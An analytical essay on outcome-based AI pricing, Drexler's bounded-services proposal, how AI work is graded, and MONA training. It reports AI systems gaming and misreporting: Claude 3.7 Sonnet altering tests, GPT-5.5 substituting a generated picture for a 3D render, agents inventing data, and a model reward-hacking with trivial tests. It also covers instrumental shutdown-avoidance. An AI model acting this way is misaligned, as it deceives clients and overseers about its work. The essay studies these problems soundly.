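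Salesforce first charged $2 per conversation, whether or not its AI agent solved anything. Salesforce (2025) then introduced Flex Credits, which it advertised as aligning cost "with business outcomes". Customers pay about ten cents for each action, even if it fails. To explain the change, Salesforce compared it with paying a lawyer $300 an hour and a neighbour's teenager $30 an hour to mow the lawn, which are both payments for effort.

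In June 2026, Salesforce announced the Help Agent, which costs $2 per resolution according to the consultancy Cyntexa. CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing* reports that buyers pay nothing when a customer leaves unsatisfied, and that the older ways of paying remain available. But under the definition a Salesforce representative gave Salesforce Ben, a site about the company's products, a case could still count as resolved if the customer gives up without leaving feedback. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts haggling over such definitions.

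Some contracts do tie payment to business results. The Information reported on 30 August 2026 that Salesforce negotiates custom contracts that charge according to how much the AI increases revenue or cuts costs. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* summarises the report and quotes a warning from the payments company Stripe. Without explicit rules for attribution, customers could dispute whether the vendor caused a sale or whether it came from a marketing campaign or the season. This is a commercial case of Holmström's problem of luck. Activant's *The Digital Payroll* (2026) cites an objection from Parloa, a seller of AI phone agents, that vendors charge a permanent premium for uncertain attribution, even after performance has stabilised.

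The same report from The Information said that OpenAI had begun letting some large customers pay only when its AI completes the job. According to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*, OpenAI hasn't announced the arrangement, its prices and terms are unknown, and TNW couldn't verify it independently. The one example is a customer support conversation that the AI handles from start to finish, so it doesn't show OpenAI accepting payment based on more distant results.

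The best available figures on how common outcome-based pricing is measure buyers' preferences, not signed contracts. TNW reports that a May 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum Group found 27% of buyers preferring outcome-based pricing and 43% preferring to pay by consumption. Activant reports that an early 2026 survey by the investment bank Piper Sandler found only 7% preferring outcome-based pricing and 37% preferring hybrids of several pricing methods. Activant had invested in a billing company, and it wrongly describes Intercom as charging only when customers confirm a solution. The surveys may also differ because a hybrid can include a fee for results. Actual use could fall outside this 7–27% range, but neither survey suggests that most buyers want to pay purely by result.

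### Payment terms and training objectives

A vendor can charge by result for a system it trained toward a different goal. OpenAI has sold access to its models by the token (a small unit of text), and nothing in the reports suggests that it trains separate models for customers who pay only on success. A system trained entirely on judges' ratings of its answers can earn its vendor $0.99 each time a customer stops asking questions. Customers can also pay for the same result a system was trained to produce, as when advertisers pay for clicks or sales.

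The promise in a contract can also differ from the payment terms. Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* gives example contracts to show when vendors should record revenue. In one, a customer pays $5 million in advance for 250,000 refund cases that the AI resolves without human help, and the vendor owes those resolutions. In another, a retailer pays $1 million a year plus $3 for each fraud attempt that the AI blocks. The vendor owes continuous access, even though part of its fee depends on success, much as a lawyer on a contingency fee owes careful work.

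In both of Deloitte's examples, however, the vendor tunes the model during the contract to raise its success rate. It has a financial reason to do so because it is paid by result, and the contract's definition of success is an obvious score to tune on. If the score is whether the customer falls silent for a day, the objective is world-directed, with a very short horizon. The system could raise that score by solving problems or by making a human agent harder to find. If the score is another model's rating of the finished conversation, the objective is output-directed, and the system is rewarded for whatever the other model rates highly. Deloitte's fraud contract counts a block as successful only if an agreed method confirms that it prevented fraud. Without that check, the vendor could earn $3 each time its system turned away a genuine shopper.

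## The proposal to divide large goals into bounded tasks

A patient who hires a surgeon under a duty of means is still in charge of the larger goal. The patient decides whether to have the operation, finds a physiotherapist afterwards and judges whether the knee is good enough. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people could use even superhuman AI in this way, giving it bounded tasks while staying in charge of the larger goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that general and extremely capable AI does not have to be an agent with goals about the world.

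### Services

Drexler (2018), in the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, took the service as his basic unit and described AI systems as doing something that someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". His example is a translation program, which turns one text into another. It will translate a chemistry textbook better if it has learned a lot about chemistry, history and human motives, but the job still ends when it has translated the last sentence.

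A service can also be an agent. A self-driving car plans and acts, but its task ends at the passenger's destination. Drexler therefore accepts the shift from tools that advise to tools that act, which Stein's download figures suggest. He rejects the idea that progress must lead to one self-improving system with open-ended goals, and instead expects a growing collection of services, including services that develop new ones. When somebody wants a job done that no existing system can do, development systems design, train and test one that can. He calls the collection "comprehensive AI services" and counts it as general intelligence, although no single system in it has to be able to do everything.

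The limits on each task matter because of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Drexler recalls a remark by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky that turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery could serve the goal of playing the best possible chess. A program that has to finish one translation using few resources gains nothing from such a project. Training that also penalises wasted computing time and side effects, as Drexler recommends, would discourage planning unrelated to the job. These limits reduce what a system can gain by misbehaving, but they don't make it do the job honestly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet altered the tests even though its coding tasks were bounded.

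### An engineering design, level by level

Drexler applies the idea to engineering design because design seems to require the kind of system that worries people, one that models the world, makes plans and discusses them with humans. He divides the design work into levels. Suppose a town wants a footbridge so that children can walk to school without using the road.

1. Conversation: one system talks with the town's staff, interprets their words and sketches, and writes an informal description of what they want.
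2. Specification: another system turns the description into technical requirements, such as an 18-metre span, a slope that wheelchairs can manage and a maximum cost. The staff and the system revise these as they learn what is possible.
3. Generate and test: a third group of systems proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the requirements. The score also covers things nobody thought to write down, such as railings that a child's head can't get stuck in. A shared library stores good designs for later projects.
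4. Screening: other systems help people check the best candidates and compare them with competing designs.
5. Deployment: the town builds the bridge, and reports of rust or wobbling inform later designs.

Separate systems develop and upgrade the ones that do this work.

The output at each level can be scored before anyone knows whether children use the bridge. A judge can check the description against what the staff said, and the specification against the description. The simulator is scored on how accurately it predicts a bridge's behaviour under load, and its score doesn't depend on which bridge the town builds. Drexler therefore concludes that no component has the task of improving itself or of maximising some measure of how the world turns out. Human engineering firms already divide the work in roughly this way. He argues that a single agent would have to perform the same steps internally,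 where nobody could inspect them.

He also argues that human involvement contributes to the process. Finding out what the town wants is part of designing the bridge, although each exchange takes somebody's time. He makes a similar argument about cancer research. But he accepts that a system can give people what they think they want and still do harm, as with foods that stimulate appetite regardless of health.

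### Why an all-purpose agent would add little

Drexler answers the market argument by starting from the same premise as Branwen, that people pay for what AI does for them. They want a car driven or a theorem proved, and no single job like these needs every ability an AI could have. Meeting demand as a whole does require a way to add new abilities, but the development services supply that. So Drexler sees no compelling reason for a customer to prefer a general, self-modifying agent.

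Drexler's collection of services already includes agents, so Branwen's proof that an agent can do anything a tool can do doesn't refute his proposal. The relevant comparison is between a collection of limited systems and one system with a standing goal. Drexler argues that the collection has practical advantages because developers can test components separately, reuse them elsewhere, ask several systems for competing proposals, and use others as critics. He concedes that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, that good development services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that somebody will probably build them unless others actively prevent it. His claim is about what buyers need, so a laboratory that builds an all-purpose agent for prestige or out of curiosity would not contradict it.

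Drexler also considers whether competition would force people to hand over their decisions. He thinks it often will for what he calls tactical decisions, since a missile-defence system or trading firm that waits for a person to approve each action may lose to one that doesn't. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, have higher stakes and involve criteria that people dispute. For these, Drexler argues, a system good enough to make an excellent decision is also good enough to offer excellent options, so people can benefit from its ability and still make the choice. In the talk, he gave the example of a military commander who asks for plans that make different trade-offs between the effect on enemy forces, civilian deaths and international opinion. The commander chooses the trade-off, so the system doesn't have to guess it.

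Leaders can still make the decisions in an emergency. They can scan a list of good options and choose by instinct, or approve in advance a strategy that includes fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does. Drexler expects senior people to keep making such decisions because they won't want to give up power.

The argument works only if the adviser isn't rewarded for steering the choice, so Drexler wants to score advice by the results expected if the client accepts it. It also depends on keeping strategy and tactics separate. A collection agency's manager can take a week to decide whether to sue a large customer, but not to decide which of 900 debtors to phone next. If software chooses whom to phone all day, the agency could end up with a policy of harassing its poorest debtors that no manager chose.

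### Who chooses the next task

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a reply to Drexler, the AI risk researcher Richard Ngo agreed that services will probably replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly all of them. But he thought the approach faced a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe and weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

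Ngo doubts that all work can be divided neatly into separate tasks. To write his reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service could maintain that understanding while another wrote the essay. He accepts that a capable AI may have internal parts, but he objects to requiring that people specify those parts and their connections, or at least be able to understand them, because systems that learn their own internal organisation have tended to do better.

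Even where the work does divide, someone has to put the pieces together. Return to the firm with the €8,000 invoice, and suppose it has one service that writes letters, another that makes phone calls and a third that arranges instalments. The mild letter has an expected value of €4,800. A phone call to ask why the customer hasn't paid brings in nothing by itself. But suppose that half the time the customer turns out to be short of cash, and an instalment plan then recovers €7,000 on average. The other half of the time the customer disputes the bill, and a corrected invoice recovers €6,000. The call is worth

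0.5 × €7,000 + 0.5 × €6,000 = €6,500

provided that somebody follows it with the right task. A service that scores calls only on courtesy and accuracy has no way to see this value. Whoever orders the call must judge it by the eventual payment. That coordinator must also notice when the pieces conflict, as when the letter sets a final deadline of Friday and the instalment service offers terms until March.

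In the footbridge example, every level could succeed and the children might still walk along the road, because the bridge lands on the wrong side of a busy junction. Drexler's design process can catch this if the staff mention the junction or the reviewers know the town, but it has no component that checks whether the children got to school.

If the coordinator is a person, only that person needs to have the world-directed objective. The firm's manager wants the money, orders the call, reads the result and orders the instalment plan, and none of the AI systems has to be trained on payments. This arrangement fits Drexler's picture best. It works as long as the manager understands the tasks and has time to follow them.

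If the coordinator is a company, its goal is spread across budgets, sales targets and bonuses, and there may be no individual who holds all of it. Drexler sees this as a strength. In his recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he calls the pattern an "agency architecture", in which teams propose plans, decision-makers choose, operating units carry out limited tasks, and reviewers report problems. He points out that nobody understands every part of a space mission, yet spacecraft reach the Moon. However, Moon programmes employ some people whose whole job is the landing and others who make sure that the parts fit.

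A company can also pursue goals that its staff don't share. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler's 2023 version of the proposal, argued that a system could drift towards bad results even if every component were ethical, as corporations made up of good people sometimes do. The commenter added that the goals of corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies can be very hard to change. Drexler answers that people can discard proposals and that plans can include arrangements for their own revision. These measures make a particular plan easy to change, but they do less to counter a sales target that rewards everyone for choosing the same kind of plan each quarter.

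The third possibility is an AI coordinator, and Ngo thinks efficiency will push firms towards it. If a chief executive can't improve on one system's strategic advice or another's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The separate systems may then merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it a more relevant threat than others. Ngo says such a coordinator would need broad knowledge of the world and would have very long tasks, since it has to carry out and monitor complicated plans. He guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator's job into bounded services as well. They would then disagree about how well the divided version competes.

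### Bounded parts that act like a whole

An AI coordinator doesn't have to be trained on later results. The firm could ask it only to recommend the next task, and a manager could score each recommendation on delivery. Let h be the record of the case so far and a the proposed next task. The foresight score is then

V(h, a) = E[U | h, a, and later tasks follow the same rule]

where U is again the value of what finally happens. Suppose the firm always carries out the task with the highest V. If the manager's estimates are accurate, a standard result in the mathematics of planning says that this gives the firm the same expected value as a planner that maximises U directly. The firm phones, learns that the customer is short of cash, offers instalments, and tries the customer's email address if the phone line goes dead. Seen from outside, this sequence passes Soares's test for wanting the money,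 since it keeps returning to the same target after each obstacle, even though every component has an output-directed objective.

The two arrangements differ when the manager's estimates are wrong. As with a single letter, training on payments can reinforce tricks that the manager would never have approved, and training on the manager's scores can reinforce misleading the manager.

Drexler expects a system of bounded parts to behave in some ways as if it had goals. He calls such behaviour a tropism, after the way plants grow towards light. For example, useful software survives because customers keep paying for it, and competition improves technology without any one system planning the improvement. He compares such a system to an economy, which also grows and acquires resources. He says it may be useful to talk about an economy's "will", but that this doesn't make the economy an agent. He adds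 that there is no standard way to add up the preferences of several agents, and that components with opposing jobs, such as a proposer and a critic, can check each other.

These points refute the claim that a collection of capable systems must turn into one agent, but people may still choose to turn it into one. In the invoice example, coordinating the services is worth €1,700 more than just sending the letter, so a vendor could charge for it. Drexler calls for more study of how connected services might develop agent-like behaviour, and describes deliberately built money-maximisers as a particularly difficult problem.

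### How well recent products fit

Four years after the report, Drexler judged that his abstract picture had held up well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised jobs, but one general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He acknowledged that this weakened his argument that a unified agent would be more complicated to build, and he thought people were likely to develop such agents even though services had made them less valuable. He also noted that language models can act out a character with goals if a user prompts them to.

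Drexler has since argued that general models make specialisation easier, because developers can fit the same model to many roles with extra training or instructions. A June 2025 post listed in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, describes even being a generalist as a specialised role. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he says that systems with many components have become dominant and that "agentic" products organise work on tasks without pursuing goals of their own. His evidence is thin for such a broad claim. To support the dominance of systems with many components, he quotes a February 2024 statement by Berkeley researchers that the best results increasingly come from them. A reader commenting on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* complained that he doesn't dwell on how structured workflows would make agents unnecessary.

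Customer support products fit Drexler's proposal fairly well. Intercom's Fin handles one conversation and can pass it to a person, while the company that bought it decides what to do about customers who keep complaining. Similarly, in travel booking, an example Drexler gave in 2023, the system suggests trips, the traveller picks one, and the system makes the reservations.

Coding agents fit Drexler's proposal to limit tasks much better than his proposal to divide the labour. A job starts when a programmer reports a bug and ends when the tests pass and the programmer accepts the change. In between, a single model can interpret the report, decide what the code should do, write a fix, run the tests and choose what to try next. These stages correspond to Drexler's levels of design, but one model can carry out all of them without a person or separate system checking the work between stages. Stein's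 data also suggest less division of labour, since general-purpose tools took a growing share of downloads.

Other recent descriptions of AI also match Drexler's only in part. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that the internet will become an ecology of people, data-collecting programs and AI agents. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, expects some people to seed it with material that helps certain systems and harms others. Like Drexler's services, these systems don't add up to a single agent, but they have no common manager to choose among plans or review the results.

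The fit is hard to judge partly because "service" is such a broad term. Ngo complained in 2019 that Drexler had replaced a fuzzy idea of general AI with a fuzzy idea of services, and almost any product that takes a request and completes it now qualifies. Asking who chooses the next task distinguishes the cases better. In a support chat, the customer mostly chooses it. In a coding session, the programmer chooses the bug and the model chooses the steps.

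These products also differ from Drexler's proposal, which relied largely on components trained for a narrow job. Most deployers set step limits, according to the survey Stein cites, but these are settings around a general model, and a firm can change them without building a new system. To have a coding agent pick its own next bug, the firm could give it access to the list of reported bugs and raise the step limit.

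## Whether the quality of a deliverable can be defined without its consequences

Dividing a large goal into bounded tasks helps only if someone can judge the quality of each piece on delivery. A programmer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug has to accept or reject the fix before anyone knows how it will behave in use, and a town has to approve a footbridge design before anyone walks on the bridge. If "good" meant only "turned out well", people could only guess at a deliverable's quality when they received it.

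### Four accounts of good work

The quality of a deliverable could mean meeting a formal specification, conforming to a professional standard or rubric, being preferred by experts who inspect it, or having good effects if used. For the letter about the €8,000 invoice, a specification could list the sum, the invoice number and the bank details. A standard could be a trade association's guidance on writing to debtors. The experts could be experienced collectors who choose between two unlabelled letters. The expected effect is the manager's foresight score.

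Only the foresight score mentions consequences, but past consequences shaped the other standards. The specification includes the bank details because customers can't pay without them. The guidance forbids false threats because such threats led to complaints and lawsuits, and collectors prefer letters like the ones they have seen debtors answer. Formal logic is an exception, since whether a step in a proof is valid does not depend on what happened to earlier proofs.

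A standard based on past consequences means a young engineer doesn't have to learn by watching bridges fall. But the standard is reliable only while the features it specifies still lead to the same results, and people observed that link under particular conditions, including who did the work. A checklist for letters may omit "read the customer's file" because the clerks always read it, but a system that optimises for the checklist may not read it. Similarly, a neat report used to be some evidence of a careful author, but software can now produce neat reports easily.

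Experts' preferences also depend on the feedback they have had. A debt collector learns within weeks whether a letter worked. Someone who reviews strategy papers may never learn which strategies succeeded, so their preferences may reflect what other reviewers like.

### Bad work and bad luck

A precise test shows when a judge can do without the later result. Let G be the verdict on the work, F the features that a judge can see at delivery, and Z the later outcome. The features suffice when

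P(G | F, Z) = P(G | F)

for every outcome Z that might occur. In words, once the judge has seen the features, learning how things turned out would not change the verdict.

G has to be the verdict the client cares about. If G meant only "meets the specification", the outcome could never change it, and every deliverable would pass the test. G is also a verdict on the work, not its result, so a customer's sudden bankruptcy doesn't change it.

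One result is usually not enough to tell bad work from bad luck. Suppose a strong letter gets 60% of such customers to pay and a weak one gets 45%, and the manager, after reading a letter, thinks it equally likely to be either. If the customer doesn't pay, the chance that the letter is strong falls only from 50% to 42%, because many customers don't pay even when the letter is strong. If the firm sends the same letter to 100 similar customers and 45 pay, the chance falls to about 1%. It is therefore best to apply the test by imagining a hundred uses of the work instead of one.

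Learning the results can change a judge's verdict for two reasons. The work may have a hidden defect, such as a wrong account number, that a more careful judge would have found. Or the judge may have examined the work fully, but nobody yet knows how work with these features affects people, and only seeing the results can reveal that. The test can also miss problems, because a result that carries no information leaves the verdict unchanged. If a company never adopts a consultant's plan, nothing that happens later will show that the plan was bad.

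### From proofs to fundraising letters

The validity of a formal proof can be defined without its consequences. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step against the rules of logic, can determine whether the proof is valid, and no later event could change that. The theorem may still be unsatisfactory, because nobody needs it or because the formal statement doesn't capture what the mathematician meant. If an AI system wrote the formal statement as well as the proof, a mathematician has to read the statement to check that it has the intended meaning.

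The quality of a translated contract can almost be defined without its consequences, since a second bilingual reader can compare it with the original line by line. This doesn't work when the translation has to produce a particular effect in its readers. Patients might misread an accurately translated leaflet about doses, and a faithful translation of an advertising slogan may not be funny.

Engineers can judge the design of an ordinary bridge without waiting to see how the bridge performs, because they have studied how steel and concrete fail and have written the results into codes. This is riskier for unfamiliar designs. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed sideways under the crowds. The design met the codes of the time, which did not deal adequately with this effect. The swaying led engineers to judge the design inadequate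 and fit dampers. That did not mean the designers had been careless, and a court applying a duty of means, which requires due care rather than a particular result, might have cleared them.

A reviewer can check whether the cases cited in a legal brief exist, whether they support the argument, and whether the lawyer has followed the court's rules. A loss in court is weak evidence against the brief, because many other things affect the result. But the court's written reasons may reveal that the lawyer missed an important precedent, a defect that a better reviewer would have caught before filing.

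Marketing plans fail the test more badly. A judge can check the budget arithmetic and the survey data, but not whether shoppers will want the product at the planned price. Sales results would help answer this, but they are hard to interpret. If sales disappoint, the plan may have been poor or a competitor may have cut its prices that month, and a firm can't repeat the launch enough times to average out the luck.

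The quality of a fundraising letter also can't be defined without its consequences, but here they are easy to measure. Suppose a charity sends one version to 10,000 people chosen at random from its mailing list and another to a different 10,000. If 2% reply to the first and 2.6% to the second, the gap is unlikely to be luck. An expert who preferred the first letter should change their mind, even though neither letter has changed.

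Whether inspection can judge a deliverable well depends largely on what people already know about how its features affect its results. A charity that has run thousands of such trials may be able to predict replies quite well. Inspection therefore works best on familiar kinds of work and is least reliable for new kinds of design or plan, where a very capable AI might add the most value.

### How evaluators grade AI work

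Most evaluations of AI on professional work use experts' preferences. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations, including compliance officers, film editors and concierges, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on real work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

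For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables from people and AI models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the experts rated the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Graders may have recognised some models' style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so the comparisons were not perfectly blind.

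When OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6%, and OpenAI's own GPT-5 scored 38.8%, according to CoinGeek. OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, the most recent published score of this kind. The July tables in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead give Elo ratings on a variant called GDPval-AA v2. These ratings come from head-to-head comparisons and don't directly show how often a model matches a professional. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of its latest flagship model, lists no GDPval score.

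Two human experts agreed on which deliverable was better only 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement is a matter of taste, since the graders considered layout and style as well as accuracy. But if both are trying to pick the work that would serve the client better, at least one is wrong whenever they disagree.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI systems on 240 freelance projects that people had already completed, mostly for clients on the marketplace Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, product designs and animated advertisements, and on average they took the freelancers 28.9 hours and cost $633. An AI system gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The AI passes if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's does, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned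 work. The researchers had tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy the listed items and still fall short of professional standards.

According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, three evaluators vote on each project, with 94.4% agreement. High agreement is to be expected because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

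Manus, the best system at launch, passed 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, still the highest on the leaderboard. The leaderboard has no results for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

| | GDPval: as good as or better than a professional | Remote Labor Index: a client would accept it |
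|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Best so far | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |

GPT-5.5 did very well on GDPval and badly on the freelance projects, although both tests compare its work with a person's. The scores probably differ mostly because the tasks do. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing and web research, while the freelance projects take about four times as long and often involve 3D models, video or audio. Either score alone would be misleading about how much paid work AI can do.

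### Defects that a quick look misses

One of the freelance projects required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model and, instead of rendering it, delivered an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge who looked only at the picture might have accepted it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems when comparing 48 human workers with four AI agent systems on 16 tasks. The agents worked much faster and more cheaply, but their work was worse, and they sometimes invented data to make it look plausible.

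The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would. The researchers set its pass threshold to match the human pass rate of about 3.3% on earlier models. On two newer models, the judge passed far more projects than the human evaluators did: 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. The threshold that matched human pass rates on earlier models was too lenient for the newer ones, whose work looked better to the judge, though much of it was still not good enough for a client.

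Even careful experts disagree about the quality of scientific papers. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, had two committees review the same submissions. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Partly because of these results, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) devised a different method in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing credits to answer each one. The researchers who wrote each submission then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

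The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed approaches similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented negative results as findings that the experiments were too small to support. A second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, went similarly.

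The evidence covers only two papers, and the judges knew that an AI had written them and may have favoured their own methods. However, the judges had spent months on the same questions, so they could see problems that a reviewer with a few hours might miss. The features visible at delivery therefore depend on who is looking. These defects weren't well hidden, since AI reviewers consulted by the agents had raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Inspection was enough to identify two clear failures, but it would be a weaker guide to which of two good papers other researchers will find more useful.

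### Passing tests and getting accepted

Software seems to be the best case for a formal specification, because a computer can run the tests in seconds. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, checked whether passing the tests is enough. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, where automated tests grade each proposed fix. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

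The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, a sign of how much such decisions vary, so METR measured each model against that 68%. Even after this adjustment, the share of AI fixes the maintainers would accept was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated score. About half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

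Some rejected fixes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, others broke code elsewhere, and some passed the tests without solving the reported problem. The tests rarely rejected a fix that a maintainer would accept. A small check of 27 problems found this in only one. So for these tasks, passing the tests was close to necessary for good work but far from sufficient.

METR leaves open that the models could do better. They had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a fix after a maintainer's comments, and better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. Maintainers' acceptance is not a fixed measure of quality either, because, as METR points out, their standards may change as AI writes and reviews more of the code.

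Acceptance is also decided at delivery, so it doesn't show whether the software crashed less or whether the project finished sooner after counting the time people spent reviewing the fixes. In an earlier study, from early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer to finish their work when they used AI. The best models at the time solved 40–52% of the SWE-bench Verified problems. METR thinks the gap between passing tests and getting accepted makes that slowdown slightly less surprising.

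GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out a good deal of work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness. But they warn that because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, high scores would not imply that AI could do whole jobs. GDPval's tasks come with the full context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less of it. GDPval also leaves out work that requires people to communicate with each other.

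The Remote Labor Index applies something like the sufficiency test to its choice of projects. It excludes work that evaluators would have to wait to judge, such as search engine optimisation (changing a website so that it appears higher in search results). But it includes advertisements, such as a 60-second video for a tree-care company, which the brief says should build viewers' trust in the brand. Evaluators can compare the animation and its timing with the freelancer's version, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether either video makes anyone trust the company.

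## Judging work by its expected results instead of its actual results

When a tree-care company's video is delivered, an experienced marketer can estimate but not know whether it will make viewers trust the brand. A developer could train a system on that estimate, which is a foresight score, and never on the sales figures that arrive months later. The system would learn to make videos that marketers expect to work. This keeps the safety advantage of a score fixed at delivery, but the system would not learn from the actual results.

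### Approval and process supervision

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent takes the action its overseer would rate most highly, instead of the one it calculates will best achieve a goal. Ought, a research organisation, drew on his ideas in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Outcome supervision means training a system on final results, while process supervision means training it on whether each step is a sensible way to do the work.

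Ought gives the example of an AI that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. Developers could train it on the returns that followed its past decisions. They could instead train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who uses AI tools to help evaluate them thoroughly. A mixed version would use predicted long-term results only to choose among decisions that the supervisor already considers about equally good.

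The case for process supervision is partly practical. A video site can measure within minutes whether a clip holds people's attention, but nobody can wait thirty years to train a system on the effects of a policy. For tasks like that, a foresight score is the only kind available. People already trust some work before seeing its results. Ought pointed out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

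Where results are quick and easy to measure, developers can usually raise any one measure by training the whole system on it. This had already beaten other approaches in image recognition and language processing when Ought wrote. Mathematics at first looked like an exception. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI (2023) reported that process supervision, which grades each step of the reasoning, led to significantly better performance, even when judged by outcomes. But later systems such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did well when trained on outcomes alone. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, has publicised a theorem that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, and attributes the earlier advantage to the training algorithms. So developers have less reason to grade each step when they can easily check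 the answer, but the theorem doesn't help with tasks where no answer arrives for decades.

### How MONA changes the objective

Grading each step doesn't stop a system from planning across steps. If training adds up the grades, the system can learn to take an early step only because it makes high grades easier to get later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, Myopic (short-sighted) Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, that removes this incentive.

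In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action at step i that maximises

r(i) + E[γ r(i+1) + γ² r(i+2) + …]

where r(i) is the reward for the current step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. MONA replaces this with

r(i) + A(i)

where A(i) is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes the estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The manager's estimate of what a phone call is worth in the invoice example is an approval in this sense. The system can still learn to make calls that pay off weeks later, but it learns this from the manager's foresight and not from the payments.

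Suppose a system writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer can see whether each test is correct but not whether the tests are thorough, so thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9. The program then passes 60% of the tests if they are thorough and all of them if they are trivial. In ordinary reinforcement learning with γ set to 1, thorough tests earn a total of 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and trivial tests earn 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, so the system learns to write trivial tests. MONA rewards the choice of tests only with the overseer's score, which is 0.9 either way. Training then gives the system no reason to switch to trivial tests or to write thorough ones, so a system that starts out writing thorough tests keeps writing them.

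Farquhar and colleagues call the trivial-test trick multi-step reward hacking, because it needs at least two steps and neither is enough alone. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the current state and reward, including the approval.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, faced roughly this choice. It wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and another model scored them for correctness but not for coverage. It then wrote code and earned a reward for passing its own tests. The researchers trained it ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same step scores. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code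 did well on those but badly on a hidden set of better tests. The MONA-trained model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones, although it had also tried writing easy tests during training. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had prompted the model to act as a "bad programmer", which they think affected its learning in subtle ways.

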